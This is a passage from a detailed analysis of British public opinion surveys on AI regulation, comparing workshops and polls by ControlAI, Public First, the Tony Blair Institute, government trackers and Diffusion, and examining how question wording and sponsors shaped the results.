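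Participants attended three workshops. Experts briefed them, and they studied real uses of AI and different approaches to regulation before discussing what regulators should aim for. They also considered how to trade off accuracy, speed and fairness, and what would make them trust the rules. They got far more information and discussion than survey respondents do, and had time to change their minds after hearing someone disagree.

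*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants ended up supporting the use of AI if there were strong safeguards, and saw accuracy and human oversight as essential. Ipsos reports that accuracy was the highest priority. Participants generally expected a tool to do at least as well in real conditions as the relevant clinician would with enough time. They also wanted shorter waits, but only once accuracy and oversight were secure. They favoured strict rules for risky uses such as diagnosis and lighter ones for paperwork, and wanted regulators to keep monitoring tools after release and step in if problems emerged.

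The published summaries give no votes from before and after the workshops, so they don't show how many participants changed their minds. The closest comparison is a poll of different people a few months earlier. In December 2025, Ipsos surveyed 2,214 adults from a probability panel, also for the Health Foundation. According to the National Commission, respondents prioritised patient safety, accountability and explainability in regulation over innovation, speed and economic benefit. The workshop participants also ranked safety above speed after hearing the evidence.

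The workshops seem to have made a difference to the details of what people wanted. Accuracy tied with explainability in the Health Foundation's poll but came first in the workshops. People who had discussed particular tools also wanted rules that varied with the risk, an answer they could not give in a poll that offered a choice between "strict rules" and encouraging companies. The polls appear to have captured the direction of opinion but missed much of what people would say if they had longer. This suggests that support for safeguards is not only a reflex, since reflexive support ought to weaken when people learn about the costs.

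This result calls for some caution. Fewer than 80 people took part, and those willing to attend a series of workshops on regulation may be unusual in other ways. The organisers chose the experts and the questions, and members of the National Commission helped to design the research and could watch the in-person discussions. People who have spent days discussing how to regulate something, for a body that advises a regulator, are unlikely to decide that it needs no regulation. However, the commission's task includes giving patients timely access to new technology, so the sponsors were not simply hoping for calls for tougher rules. Participants still treated speed as secondary.

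Discussions with other groups had similar results. The charity National Voices held online focus groups for the commission with young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. All three groups put safety ahead of innovation, although carers disagreed about how much speed they would give up for reassurance. People with learning disabilities wanted clear limits on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Wider research is limited. A Health Foundation review of British research on AI in health care included 32 studies. Few of them dealt directly with regulation, and many had small, unrepresentative samples.

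### From health care to frontier AI

The workshops were about health-care AI, which differs from frontier AI, and they did not consider Labour's pledge. A tool that reads scans does one task, so researchers can compare it with a radiologist, but there is no equally obvious standard for a frontier model. Participants also relied heavily on the idea that a clinician would check the tool's output, but no one can check every answer that a general-purpose model gives to the public. The dangers that a frontier AI bill would address, such as a model helping with a cyberattack, could also affect people who have never used the model.

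The legal starting points also differ. The MHRA already regulates AI as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and the participants were discussing how to improve that system. Labour promised duties for companies that develop models, where little law exists. Birtwistle told a UK parliamentary committee that very few rules apply to developing or selling AI, except in safety-critical fields such as medicine. Asking for better rules in a field where people already expect them is easier than deciding whether to create a new regime and accept what it might cost.

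Most other exercises have also been about uses of AI, so they do not fill the gap. Before the government's 2023 white paper, BritainThinks held focus groups and polled people on transparency, fairness and accountability, and tested five uses of AI against those principles. The public dialogue in ai@cam's *AI and the Missions for Government* covered health, policing, education and energy. In a 2023 review of such research, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that people's views vary with the use and with the risks and benefits they see, so a panel on frontier models may not reach the same conclusions as one on hospital scans.

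The general approach probably does carry over. People who had time to think wanted to put evidence before speed, and they wanted more scrutiny where the danger was greater and a regulator able to act after release. A frontier AI bill aimed at the few most powerful models would meet the wish for more scrutiny of greater dangers, provided people accepted that those models were the most dangerous. Support for pre-release testing is less certain. The workshop participants did not want regulators to rely only on approval before release, so a bill that required one round of tests and no monitoring afterwards would fall short of what they asked for.

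The two subjects already overlap when people ask a general chatbot about their health. The National Commission found that this was widespread, especially among the young, though people trusted such advice less than traditional sources. In the King's poll, 59% of those who had used AI for health advice said it had been good for their physical health. Yet a chatbot may fall outside the rules on medical devices if its maker does not intend it for medical use, even when it answers the same question as a tool the MHRA regulates.

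## YouGov's polls for the campaign group ControlAI

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It commissioned YouGov to poll the British public in October 2023 and again in January 2025. The second poll's questions were closer to Labour's promised bill than those in the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys, because they covered licences for developers and legal powers for AISI. The best-known result is that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Support for a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI was much lower, at 60%.

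### October 2023

YouGov questioned 2,086 adults online on 18 and 19 October 2023, according to ControlAI's *Poll Results*. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) noted that ControlAI was campaigning in London ahead of the British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) gives the share opposed to six of the measures. The last column below shows the remainder.

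| Measure | Support | Oppose | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deepfakes made without consent | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Global watchdog for AI | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Companies must register large training runs | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Rules on creating models, not only on releasing them | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| Limits on models that we do not understand | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| Slowing the increase in AI's capabilities | 57% | 24% | 19% |

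A training run is the long computation in which a company builds a model from data. Few respondents can have known that, yet only 18% said they did not know whether companies should register large training runs. ControlAI took this as a sign of firm support, but many people probably answered an easier question, such as whether big technology companies should tell the authorities what they are doing. They may well hold that view sincerely, but it is little help in deciding which training runs a law should cover.

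ControlAI also pointed out that respondents supported every regulation put to them. Acquiescence bias could produce that pattern, and ControlAI reports no statement that opposed regulation, such as one in favour of leaving companies alone. But support ranged from 57% to 86% and opposition from 5% to 24%, so most people were not simply agreeing with everything.

The write-up calls the respondents "voters", although YouGov weighted the sample to represent all adults. Support for the watchdog was 85% among Remain voters and 81% among Leave voters but only 78% in the whole sample, so it must have been lower among people who did not vote in the EU referendum. If they made up a quarter of the sample, about 63% of them supported the watchdog. Many were probably too young to vote in 2016, or take little interest in politics. The higher figures among people who do vote matter more to a party worried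 about losing votes.

Support was also fairly even across the parties. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters alike wanted policy to stop AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. Labour voters were more likely than Conservatives to call AI an important issue for public policy, by 73% to 63%. Leave voters were more likely than Remain voters to support an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, by 69% to 60%, a gap too large to be chance given the likely size of the groups. In the 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, people with authoritarian values were somewhat less likely to find AI laws reassuring. A ban may therefore appeal to some people who are unenthusiastic about regulation in general.

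ControlAI concluded that neither main party would alienate many of its voters by acting on AI safety. This is a reasonable inference from the figures, but it does not imply that a party would lose support by failing to pass an AI safety law.

### January 2025

YouGov ran the second poll online on 16 and 17 January 2025, with 2,344 adults. Keir Starmer had just launched a plan to use AI for economic growth, promising that it would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists these levels of support:

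| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Safety regime for AI development, which Time described as proof of safety before release | 87% |
| Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
| Legal accountability of companies for harm caused by AI | 82% |
| Monitoring of large compute clusters, the banks of chips used to build models | 76% |
| Ban on AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
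| AISI as a regulator | 74% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Licensing regime | 71% |
| Ban on AI that could improve itself | 63% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

Some of these figures hardly differ from those of 2023, when 74% supported preventing AI from quickly becoming superhuman and 60% wanted policy to prevent superintelligent AI altogether. GovAI warns that survey results depend heavily on timing and framing. Both polls used ControlAI's framing, but the first took place when politicians were talking about the dangers of AI and the second when they were talking about growth, so the timing seems to have made little difference.

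The summary of the 2025 poll gives only the shares in favour and paraphrases the questions. It leaves out the order of the questions, any introductory text, the "don't know" shares and the results by party, any of which could change how the figures should be interpreted. For example, if the question about AI escaping its environment came first, it could have raised support for proof of safety. The party results would matter because there had been a general election since the first poll.

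The paraphrases also vary. ControlAI writes of a "safety regime for AI development", while *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), an article for Time, describes a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. A safety regime could be much looser than that. Two accounts of a 2023 result also differ. One reports that 69% thought the government should be able to regulate the most advanced AI, and the other that 69% thought it should do so.

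The 82% support for compulsory testing by AISI is the closest match to the promised bill, because the question named AISI as the tester and covered only advanced models. It is therefore a better measure of public support for Labour's policy than the more famous 87%. The Ada Lovelace Institute later found the same level of support for mandatory safety testing of AI in general.

The 74% support for making AISI a regulator is a little harder to interpret. Perrigo calls it support for a Labour pledge to put the institute into law, but the manifesto's sentence on binding regulation does not mention the institute. If YouGov named Labour in the question, some people may have been giving their opinion of the party. The institute was also still called the AI Safety Institute, and having "safety" in the name makes it easier for people who have never heard of the institute to support giving it powers.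 However, *UK AI Compass* later reported that 78% wanted the renamed AISI, or something similar, to have "real powers", which suggests that the name made little difference.

### What the 87% agreed to

A respondent who opposes a law requiring proof of safety has to accept that companies may release AI they have not shown to be safe. Someone could reasonably oppose the law because the cost of proof might hurt small firms most and leave the market to large ones, or because a British law would not stop a company from releasing the same model elsewhere. But respondents would have to think of these objections themselves, in the few seconds most people spend on a question. Even BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, which calls the ban a "futile endeavor," finds "nothing wrong" with making developers prove their systems safe.

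It is also unclear what "prove" requires. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests, chosen at random from those that users might make, and the model refuses them all. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which here is 3 in 10,000. If users then made a million such requests, the model could comply with up to about 300 of them. Attackers would succeed more often, because they look for requests that work. More tests without a failure would lower the possible failure rate but never bring it to zero, so a law would have to say how much risk is acceptable and who decides whether a developer has met the standard.

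Very different laws would fit the description. Respondents could have had any of these in mind:

- Developers must publish the results of their own safety tests before releasing a model.
- AISI must test the most powerful models and can block the release of any that fail.
- No developer may release a model until it has shown that the model cannot cause serious harm, even if no current model would pass.

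The first would add little to what the leading companies already do voluntarily. The second would go further than the bill ministers were reportedly planning, which would have required companies to hand over their models for testing. As with the Ada Lovelace Institute's similar statement, the 87% could include both people who want only the first and people who want the third.

Another problem is that Labour promised to regulate a handful of developers, while Perrigo's description refers to "AI developers" without any limit. Taken literally, this would require even a two-person firm selling an app that sorts holiday photos to prove its product safe. Some respondents may have assumed that the law would apply only to powerful systems, while others may have wanted it to cover everything.

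Neither account of the question mentions a cost or a delay. This may have mattered less than one would expect, since the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement mentioned delay and was just as popular. The lack of a rival option probably matters more, since forced-choice questions on health care produced lower figures. A forced choice about frontier models, like the one Diffusion used in December 2025, is therefore a better test of the size of the majority.

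A poll for the AI Safety Communications Centre (AISCC) reproduced the result, with 83% saying governments should require companies to prove their models safe before release, according to PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. A fluke is therefore very unlikely, but the AISCC poll does not settle what "prove" means, because its wording was nearly the same and AISCC, like ControlAI, exists to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

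### From proof to a ban

Since 87% supported proof of safety and 60% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, at least 27% of respondents supported the first but either opposed the second or were unsure about it. The 2023 figures suggest that as measures become more drastic, people tend to become opposed rather than unsure. In that year, 11% opposed limits on models that nobody understands and 24% opposed slowing AI's progress, while about a fifth neither supported nor opposed each measure.

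American opinion follows a similar pattern. In polling by the AI Policy Institute, which PauseAI also lists, 70% of Americans supported preventing AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" and 14% opposed it. A treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI had 49% support and 20% opposition. In Britain in 2023, 74% supported the first proposal and 60% the second, a smaller gap than in America.

Support seems to depend on how drastic a measure sounds, which is not always how drastic it would be. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that no one should pursue superintelligence "until we know how to prove that they're safe". If nobody yet knows how, a law requiring proof would keep smarter-than-human AI off the market, as a ban would, and perhaps many less capable models too. The ban would differ mainly by stopping companies from building smarter-than-human systems. On this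 reading, the proof requirement could restrict ordinary products more than the ban, even though it was more popular. Most people who wanted proof but not a ban must have understood "prove" in a weaker sense.

Wording may also explain the gap between two of the narrower bans. Three-quarters of respondents would prohibit AI that could escape its environment, while 63% would prohibit AI that could make itself smarter or more powerful. "Escape" sounds sinister to anyone, but "improve" is normally a word of praise. People who fear superintelligence, however, worry about self-improvement at least as much as escape, because it could make an AI much more capable before anyone had time to react.

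A 60% majority is still large for a ban on a whole class of technology, although in January 2025 the ban would not have taken away any product people used. Other polling suggests that the dislike of superintelligence is real. Only 21% of UK adults told Public First, a research company, that trying to create it was a good idea. But 40% had not known that leading laboratories were trying to create it, which means many people were forming a view as they answered. The dislike did not extend to AI research in general. A ban on new research was the only policy Public First tested that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

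Support for the measures closest to Labour's pledge falls between the highest and lowest results, at 71% for licensing, 74% for AISI as a regulator and 82% for compulsory tests. Even if each figure were ten points lower with better questions, all three measures would still have clear majority support.

### What the client chose and what YouGov controlled

ControlAI has a strong interest in these results. It wants a ban on superintelligence, and its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. It describes the measures in the 2025 poll as "specific interventions championed by ControlAI", so YouGov was measuring support for the group's own programme. The published results include no questions about alternatives, such as relying on existing regulators or waiting for an international agreement.

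YouGov's control probably extended to the wording of the questions, as well as the sample and the weights. YouGov's *ANZ C-suite perspectives on agentic AI* (2025), a survey of executives in Australia and New Zealand, notes that YouGov designed the questionnaire "in consultation with" the client, the software company Salesforce. A pollster in that position can refuse a grossly leading question, and YouGov has good commercial reasons to do so, since newspapers and political parties pay for its figures only while they trust them.

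YouGov can also influence how clients publish its polls. GLA Opinion Research's *AI for Londoners Polling* (2025), which presents a YouGov survey for the Greater London Authority, states that both organisations must consent to publication. If ControlAI's contract was similar, YouGov could have stopped it from printing a false figure. But YouGov is unlikely to check every adjective in a client's press release, or to decide which accurate figure goes in the headline.

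About 87% of a reasonable sample very probably did support the proposal YouGov put to them, with a sampling error of only about 1.4 points either way, so the polls should not be dismissed as propaganda. The sponsor's influence lies in the choice of questions and in their failure to mention drawbacks. Readers who suspect that this inflated the results can compare them with polls from organisations that want faster adoption of AI, and with questions that YouGov asks without a sponsor. ControlAI does not seem to have published another poll of the UK public since January 2025.

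### The poll as a lobbying tool

ControlAI gave the 2025 results to Time, which published them on 6 February, days before world leaders met in Paris to discuss AI. The results appeared with a statement in which 16 British lawmakers from both main parties called on the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Miotti told Perrigo that the public wanted the government's promises met. The poll was the evidence for that claim, but the published results do not show how many respondents knew that Labour had made any promise about AI.

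By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The article attributes this almost entirely to approaching politicians with whom the group had no earlier connection. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians since November 2024, as well as the prime minister's office. It also drafted a full bill with lawyers' help and presented it to Downing Street, according to its *Campaign Statement*. The poll may have helped ControlAI gain access to politicians, but the number of signatures is not evidence of that, because the group was lobbying in person throughout.

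In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI published their letter (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They were backing a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a few days earlier, and the government said it was not the right approach. Such a ban had the least support of the measures in ControlAI's 2025 poll, and Labour had never promised one.

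## Polls by government and by institutes that favour faster adoption

Surveys by the government, and by organisations that want Britain to adopt AI faster, have also found majority support for regulating it. They differ from ControlAI's surveys mainly in their questions and in the results their publishers emphasise. In the largest, which the government published in July 2026, 80% of adults agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer.

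### Labels, liability and caution

The Center for Data Innovation is a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose stated mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity". Public First polled more than 2,000 UK adults in partnership with the center in 2024, shortly before Rishi Sunak called the general election. It showed them a list of policies and let them say that a policy was not necessary now but might be later. Public First reported these shares in favour of acting now:

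| Measure | In favour now |
|---|---|
| Clear marking of AI-generated content | 76% |
| Legal liability of AI companies for negative outcomes | 70% |
| Disclosure of details about models, including training data and safety testing | 68% |
| An intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety and security | 68% |
| Ban on exporting advanced AI to hostile governments | 65% |
| Tracking of data centres and advanced chips | 63% |

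These figures are more impressive than the same figures from a yes-or-no question would be, because people who only vaguely liked a policy could choose to wait. The disclosure measure is the closest to what Labour planned, since Peter Kyle had proposed a few months earlier that companies should have to share information about their tests. The liability measure is much broader than it sounds, because it would make companies liable for "any negative outcomes from the use of their technology", which could include fraud a customer committed with a chatbot's help.

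In the same survey, 56% agreed that Britain needed to move cautiously before making new laws and regulations, to avoid unintended consequences. Since 76% wanted labels now, at least 32% must have wanted both labels and caution. By the same calculation, at least 26% wanted both liability and caution.

These people were not necessarily confused. A label on an AI-generated picture is easy to imagine and seems unlikely to do much damage, while "new laws and regulations" is a broad phrase that could include rules Parliament has rushed and got wrong. Being cautious can also mean drafting a law carefully rather than delaying it. The statement could therefore have appealed to people who wanted the frontier AI bill after a proper consultation as well as to people who wanted no bill at all.

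The statement was also hard to reject, like ControlAI's proposal that developers should prove their systems safe. Anyone who disagreed with the statement would have seemed unconcerned about unintended consequences. Asking people to choose between legislating soon, at the risk of mistakes, and waiting, at the risk of harm in the meantime, would have shown more clearly what they wanted.

In its press release, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*, ITIF reported the figures for labels and liability, then contrasted them with the "solid majority" who favoured caution. It could as accurately have said that each of the ten most popular measures had at least as much support as caution. The tenth, government-sponsored retraining for people at risk of losing their jobs to AI, matched caution at 56%.

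### The choice that mentioned China

Public First then asked respondents to choose between two priorities for the UK. One was to develop AI rapidly and stay at the technological frontier, so that the UK had the world's most powerful systems. The other was to develop AI responsibly, even if this meant "slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead". Responsible development was chosen by 43% and rapid development by 39%, while 18% were unsure. Chance alone could produce a gap of about four points in a sample of this size, so the result is close to a tie.

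Caution did much better in the Health Foundation's forced choices, where it led by more than 40 points on evidence and strict rules. This is probably mainly because the health questions set caution against speed or investment, while Public First's question set it against a rival power gaining the lead in an important technology. When Public First asked people to explain their choice, those who favoured the frontier mostly cited the danger of falling behind. Those who favoured responsibility had a wider range of worries, from rushed decisions to risks that nobody yet understood.

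The result suggests that nine in ten people may not go on supporting regulation if it has serious drawbacks. It is less useful as a test of support for the frontier AI bill, which would apply mainly to American-owned companies. Requiring them to hand over a model for testing in Britain would not obviously help China overtake them. The question also implied that Britain could have the most powerful systems in the world if it hurried, which few experts would have thought likely in 2024. A fairer drawback to ask about would be that a company might release its new model in Britain some months late, or not at all.

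Respondents to the survey had a clearer preference on the pace of work towards AI far more intelligent than humans, with 40% wanting to slow it down, 35% wanting to keep roughly to the current pace and 10% wanting to speed it up. ControlAI had found 57% in favour of slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, but had not offered the current pace as an alternative.

### The Tony Blair Institute and trust

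The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former Labour prime minister, supports the government's plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. It commissioned Ipsos to survey 3,727 people aged 16 and over between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Ipsos used a probability panel that it recruits by post, and it gives devices and data to members without internet access.

The institute's main finding, in Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), was that 39% saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as more of an opportunity. Anyone who has seen the first figure given as 38% can check it against the tables in Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025), where 1,463 of 3,727 weighted respondents, or 39.3%, chose risk. The 38% in the institute's paper is the share who named lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using it. The tables also give the numbers for three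 other questions, from which these percentages follow:

| AI's effect on | More of a risk | More of an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| UK society | 45% | 16% |
| The UK economy | 39% | 20% |
| UK public services | 38% | 23% |
| The respondent personally | 31% | 23% |

On national security, 59% saw AI as a risk. On all four questions in the table, more people saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity, by nearly three to one on the question about society. The institute nevertheless wrote that the public generally views AI "as much of a risk as an opportunity", and that views of its personal effects were "finely balanced". Its example was people aged 45 to 54, who split 29% to 27%.

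Respondents who saw AI as a risk to the economy might have been thinking of lost jobs, which safety tests on new models would not prevent.

The institute relied on the survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes for evidence on regulation. It reported that the public expects the government to help make AI safe rather than leave this entirely to companies, and it captioned one chart with the claim that a majority considers AI safety the government's responsibility. But the survey had asked about powers for "the government or independent regulators", so someone who wanted ministers to have no role in AI could have counted towards that majority. When the survey asked directly who should be responsible, an independent regulator and the companies tied.

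The institute also wrote that more than 70% would be more comfortable with "stricter" laws, though the original question did not use that word. The institute is keen on adoption, yet its wording made public demand for regulation sound slightly stronger than it was. Its paper used the same interviews, so it is not a second measurement of that demand.

### From trust to adoption

The institute cares about public opinion because it thinks distrust will slow the spread of useful AI. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. In the institute's regression, which controlled for age, sex, income, education and some other differences, weekly users were still 20% more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society, while people who cited distrust of AI content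 as a barrier were 13% less likely to do so.

The institute inferred from this a "self-reinforcing spiral", in which people who trust AI use it more and people who use it come to trust it. The survey cannot establish that using AI builds trust, which is the important part of the claim for policy. People who liked the idea of AI probably tried it first, and a regression on answers from a single week cannot separate their original enthusiasm from the effect of using the tools. The institute acknowledged this and warned against treating its results as evidence of causation. Researchers could test the claim by giving a random half of a group of non-users training and a free subscription, then comparing both halves' opinions a few months later.

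Some evidence also suggests that familiarity is not enough. The institute noted that concern about particular uses of AI had risen since 2022, although the public had become more familiar with the technology. It suggested that greater awareness might be drawing people's attention to problems.

Its recommendations therefore go beyond persuading people to try AI. It wanted the government to test public-sector systems in real conditions and publish the results, offer training, and give existing regulators more money and expertise. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* quotes a comment that governments have a legitimate role in "building healthy public attitudes" as well as in making AI safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute has similarly argued that safe products win confidence and spread sooner. Both institutes see trust as necessary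 for adoption, but the Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that Britain needs new binding rules, while the other mostly wants to strengthen the present system.

The Tony Blair Institute advised ministers to avoid "a big, all-encompassing 'AI bill'", but it did not oppose Labour's pledge and supported their ambition to deal with the safety of frontier models. Less than three months later, Liz Kendall told MPs in almost the same words that she was not planning such a bill. Whether or not she took the wording from the institute, its advice gave no reason to drop a short bill aimed at a handful of companies.

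The institute linked public trust in AI to Labour's ability to defeat populists at the next election. It gave no figures on how people would vote, so the link was a political judgement rather than a finding.

### What the government's tracker asked

The government began a survey series, the Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker, in 2021. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit, ran it and kept running it after becoming the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. For the fourth round, in July and August 2024, the research company Savanta surveyed 4,947 people online and another 200, who had very few digital skills, by telephone. The online respondents came through Cint, a marketplace for survey panels, so they were not a random sample.

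The tracker has included many questions about data, trust and the uses of AI, but few about rules. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), respondents chose up to three areas that governments should "carefully manage" so that AI did not harm users. The most common choices were healthcare (29%), the military (26%) and banking and finance (25%).

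This question cannot show how many people want regulation, because it assumes that governments should manage something. It also cannot show whether demand is rising or falling. The share choosing healthcare had fallen since 2022, and the department suggested that confidence in how AI is governed might be growing. But people had only three choices each, so the share may have fallen because they had become more worried about banks. The question also did not distinguish new laws from guidance or from better enforcement of existing laws.

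The previous round asked about dangers that a frontier AI bill might address. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports that in August 2023, 34% chose humans losing control of AI as one of the greatest risks, and 23% chose the use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism. The report's section on the need for AI governance again covered only the areas that governments should manage, not whether people wanted a law to deal with loss of control.

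That round also included an experiment on safeguards. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary AI systems, and the researchers measured how much each feature influenced their choices. Half the sample saw a risk on its own, such as the theft of personal information, and the other half saw the same risk with a safeguard. Without a safeguard, theft put people off the most, while some other risks made little difference or even made a system slightly more appealing. Adding a safeguard reduced the influence of most risks, in either direction, so theft, for example, put people off less. But the AI's purpose accounted for more than 60% of people's choices in both halves, and the risks for about 24%. Safeguards seem to help a little, but few people will welcome a use of AI they dislike because it has a safeguard.

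In the 2024 round, 67% of respondents trusted regulators to act in their best interest, and 38% trusted the government to do so. If that gap affects views on AI, a bill that set up an independent regulator might be more popular than one that gave the same powers to a minister. The tracker did not test this.

### Four questions about legislation

The government first asked directly about legislation in a new survey, the Public Engagement Survey. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the research company Verian sent letters to a random sample of almost 84,000 addresses, and people could answer online or on paper. The final data covered 30,698 people, about eight times as many as the Tony Blair Institute's study. An estimated 21% of adults at the sampled addresses took part, so non-response is a much bigger source of uncertainty than sampling error, which is about half a percentage point either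 way.

Respondents said how far they agreed that "Government legislation for AI is needed to" do each of four things. DSIT (2026) published these results:

| Purpose of the legislation | Strongly agree | Tend to agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI systems safer | 59% | 21% | 80% |
| Improve transparency about AI system development | 55% | 23% | 78% |
| Prevent AI replacing jobs | 50% | 21% | 71% |
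| Reduce bias in AI systems | 49% | 22% | 71% |

This is the best evidence so far of support for AI laws in principle, because the question was about legislation rather than comfort, the sample was large and random, and the sponsor had no obvious interest in a high figure. The paper questionnaire was also fairly balanced up to that question, listing 13 possible benefits of AI and then 13 possible concerns, from inaccurate information to AI that nobody can control.

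All four statements, however, favoured legislation and none mentioned a drawback, so someone inclined to agree could have ticked the same column each time. The result on jobs is a reason for caution. A law that really prevented AI from replacing jobs would be drastic and would stop many of the savings that ministers hope AI will bring to public services, yet it was as popular as a law against bias. Public First had found 56% support for the broader idea that governments should try to prevent AI or robots from taking over human jobs. Many of the 71% probably wanted protection rather than a ban on automation.

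"Safer" is just as vague. It could refer to chatbots that give children bad advice, to driverless cars or to models that help people build weapons. DSIT did not ask about pre-release testing, licences, a new regulator, penalties or frontier AI, although Labour had promised binding rules on frontier developers more than a year before fieldwork began. With one question on compulsory tests and another on a possible delay to new products, the department could have measured support for the governing party's pledge more accurately than any campaign group had.

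The department also gave the result little prominence. The key findings at the start of its report cover awareness of AI, how many people use it, its most popular benefit and the fear that it may be inaccurate, but not legislation, which four in five adults wanted for safer AI. The results on legislation come near the end, where the department writes that "at least two thirds" thought laws were needed for each purpose, although the lowest of the four figures was 71%. Official statisticians may have chosen this order without any political motive, since the survey covers everything from broadband to attitudes to science.

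### How ministers and officials used the evidence

In her foreword to the 2024 tracker, Feryal Clark, then minister for AI, wrote that its findings would "continue to shape the government's approach to data and AI". She discussed public services, digital identity and a planned National Data Library, but not the law Labour had promised six months earlier. This seems to be the only clear case of a minister using either survey.

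Officials under the previous government had linked the tracker more directly to regulation. The CDEI said in *The tide is changing* (2023) that the tracker would continue to "underpin" policy on AI and data. Two of the unit's staff, Sylvie Hobden and Dea Begaj, said in UKAuthority's *Survey shows mixed public attitudes towards data and AI* that the survey would help ensure that the guardrails in the government's "proportionate and context based approach" earned public trust. That approach relied on existing regulators, and the tracker suited it well because its questions were about where AI needed careful management rather than whether Britain needed a new law.

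The 80% figure was less convenient for ministers. DSIT published it on 16 July 2026, and in August Kanishka Narayan was still defending voluntary tests of frontier models. He could have argued correctly that the survey had not asked about such tests, though his own department had left them out.

### The size of the sponsor's influence

Public First asked about an international watchdog, tracking computing power and company liability, in proposals closely resembling ones that ControlAI had tested. Support for these measures was 10 to 13 points lower in Public First's survey than in ControlAI's polls. The dates and wording differed, and Public First's respondents could answer "later", so the sponsors' preferences may explain only part of the gap. Each measure had a clear majority even in Public First's survey.

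The choice of drawback made a much bigger difference. Large majorities supported rules when a question mentioned no drawback or only a delay, but respondents split almost evenly when the drawback was letting China take the lead. Sponsors have little reason to ask about a drawback that would weaken their case, whether they want regulation or fear it. None of these sponsors asked people to weigh safety tests on frontier models against the drawbacks such tests would probably have in Britain.

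## The Diffusion survey of December 2025

Diffusion, a strategy firm, surveyed 2,911 UK adults in late 2025. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) claims that worry about AI is costing Labour votes. It reports that people who had left Labour since the general election were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. The difference is probably real, but it does not show that AI made anyone leave. The survey is better evidence on regulation, because respondents had to choose between opposed statements. 78% wanted the government to have powers over risky AI systems, and 10% preferred to trust the companies.

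### The sample and its past votes

Diffusion ran the survey with CPS Insights, a research company, and YouGov collected the answers from an online panel between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic body, paid for the work. Daniel Stone, Diffusion's executive director, writes that the foundation had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions, and declares no competing interests. But Diffusion advises governments, foundations, campaign groups and companies on AI policy and how to present it, and this advice is worth more if politicians believe that AI can win or lose them votes.

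The sample included extra interviews with 250 Black adults, 250 Asian adults and 400 people in seats won by less than three percentage points. Weighting by age, sex, region, ethnicity and education then reduced the two ethnic groups to their share of the population. The weights ignored how close a seat was, and people in these marginal seats still made up 17% of the weighted sample, probably more than their true share. The analysts gave no weight to 137 people who would not state their ethnicity or education, which left a base of 2,774.

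Stone gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, which makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,300 people. A simple random sample of 2,774 would have a margin of 1.9 points. The extra interviews and the weighting probably explain most of the difference. The usual doubts about volunteer panels also apply.

Unlike most British political polls, this one was not weighted by past vote. A third of respondents said they had voted Labour in 2024, and only 17% said they had not voted. Verian (2026) weighted its own poll to match the election result and the adult population, which put those shares at 19% and 46%. Either Diffusion's sample contained far too many voters, especially Labour ones, or many respondents misremembered whether or how they had voted. This matters little for the questions about regulation, but more for any claim about who has stopped supporting Labour.

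### Six attitude groups

Stone sorted respondents into six groups with latent class analysis, which assumes that a sample contains several hidden types of people, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer finds the probabilities and group sizes that best fit the answers, then estimates which type each person most resembles. The analyst chooses the number of types, and Stone chose six, partly on a statistical score that penalises extra groups and partly because six were easy to interpret. An earlier study in California had used five, and Stone split its "Disengaged" group in two.

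The groups are based on how concerned or excited people were about AI, whether they thought it was moving too fast, who they expected would benefit from it, and who they trusted.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | Trust government to control AI | Want strong laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | 41% | 69% |
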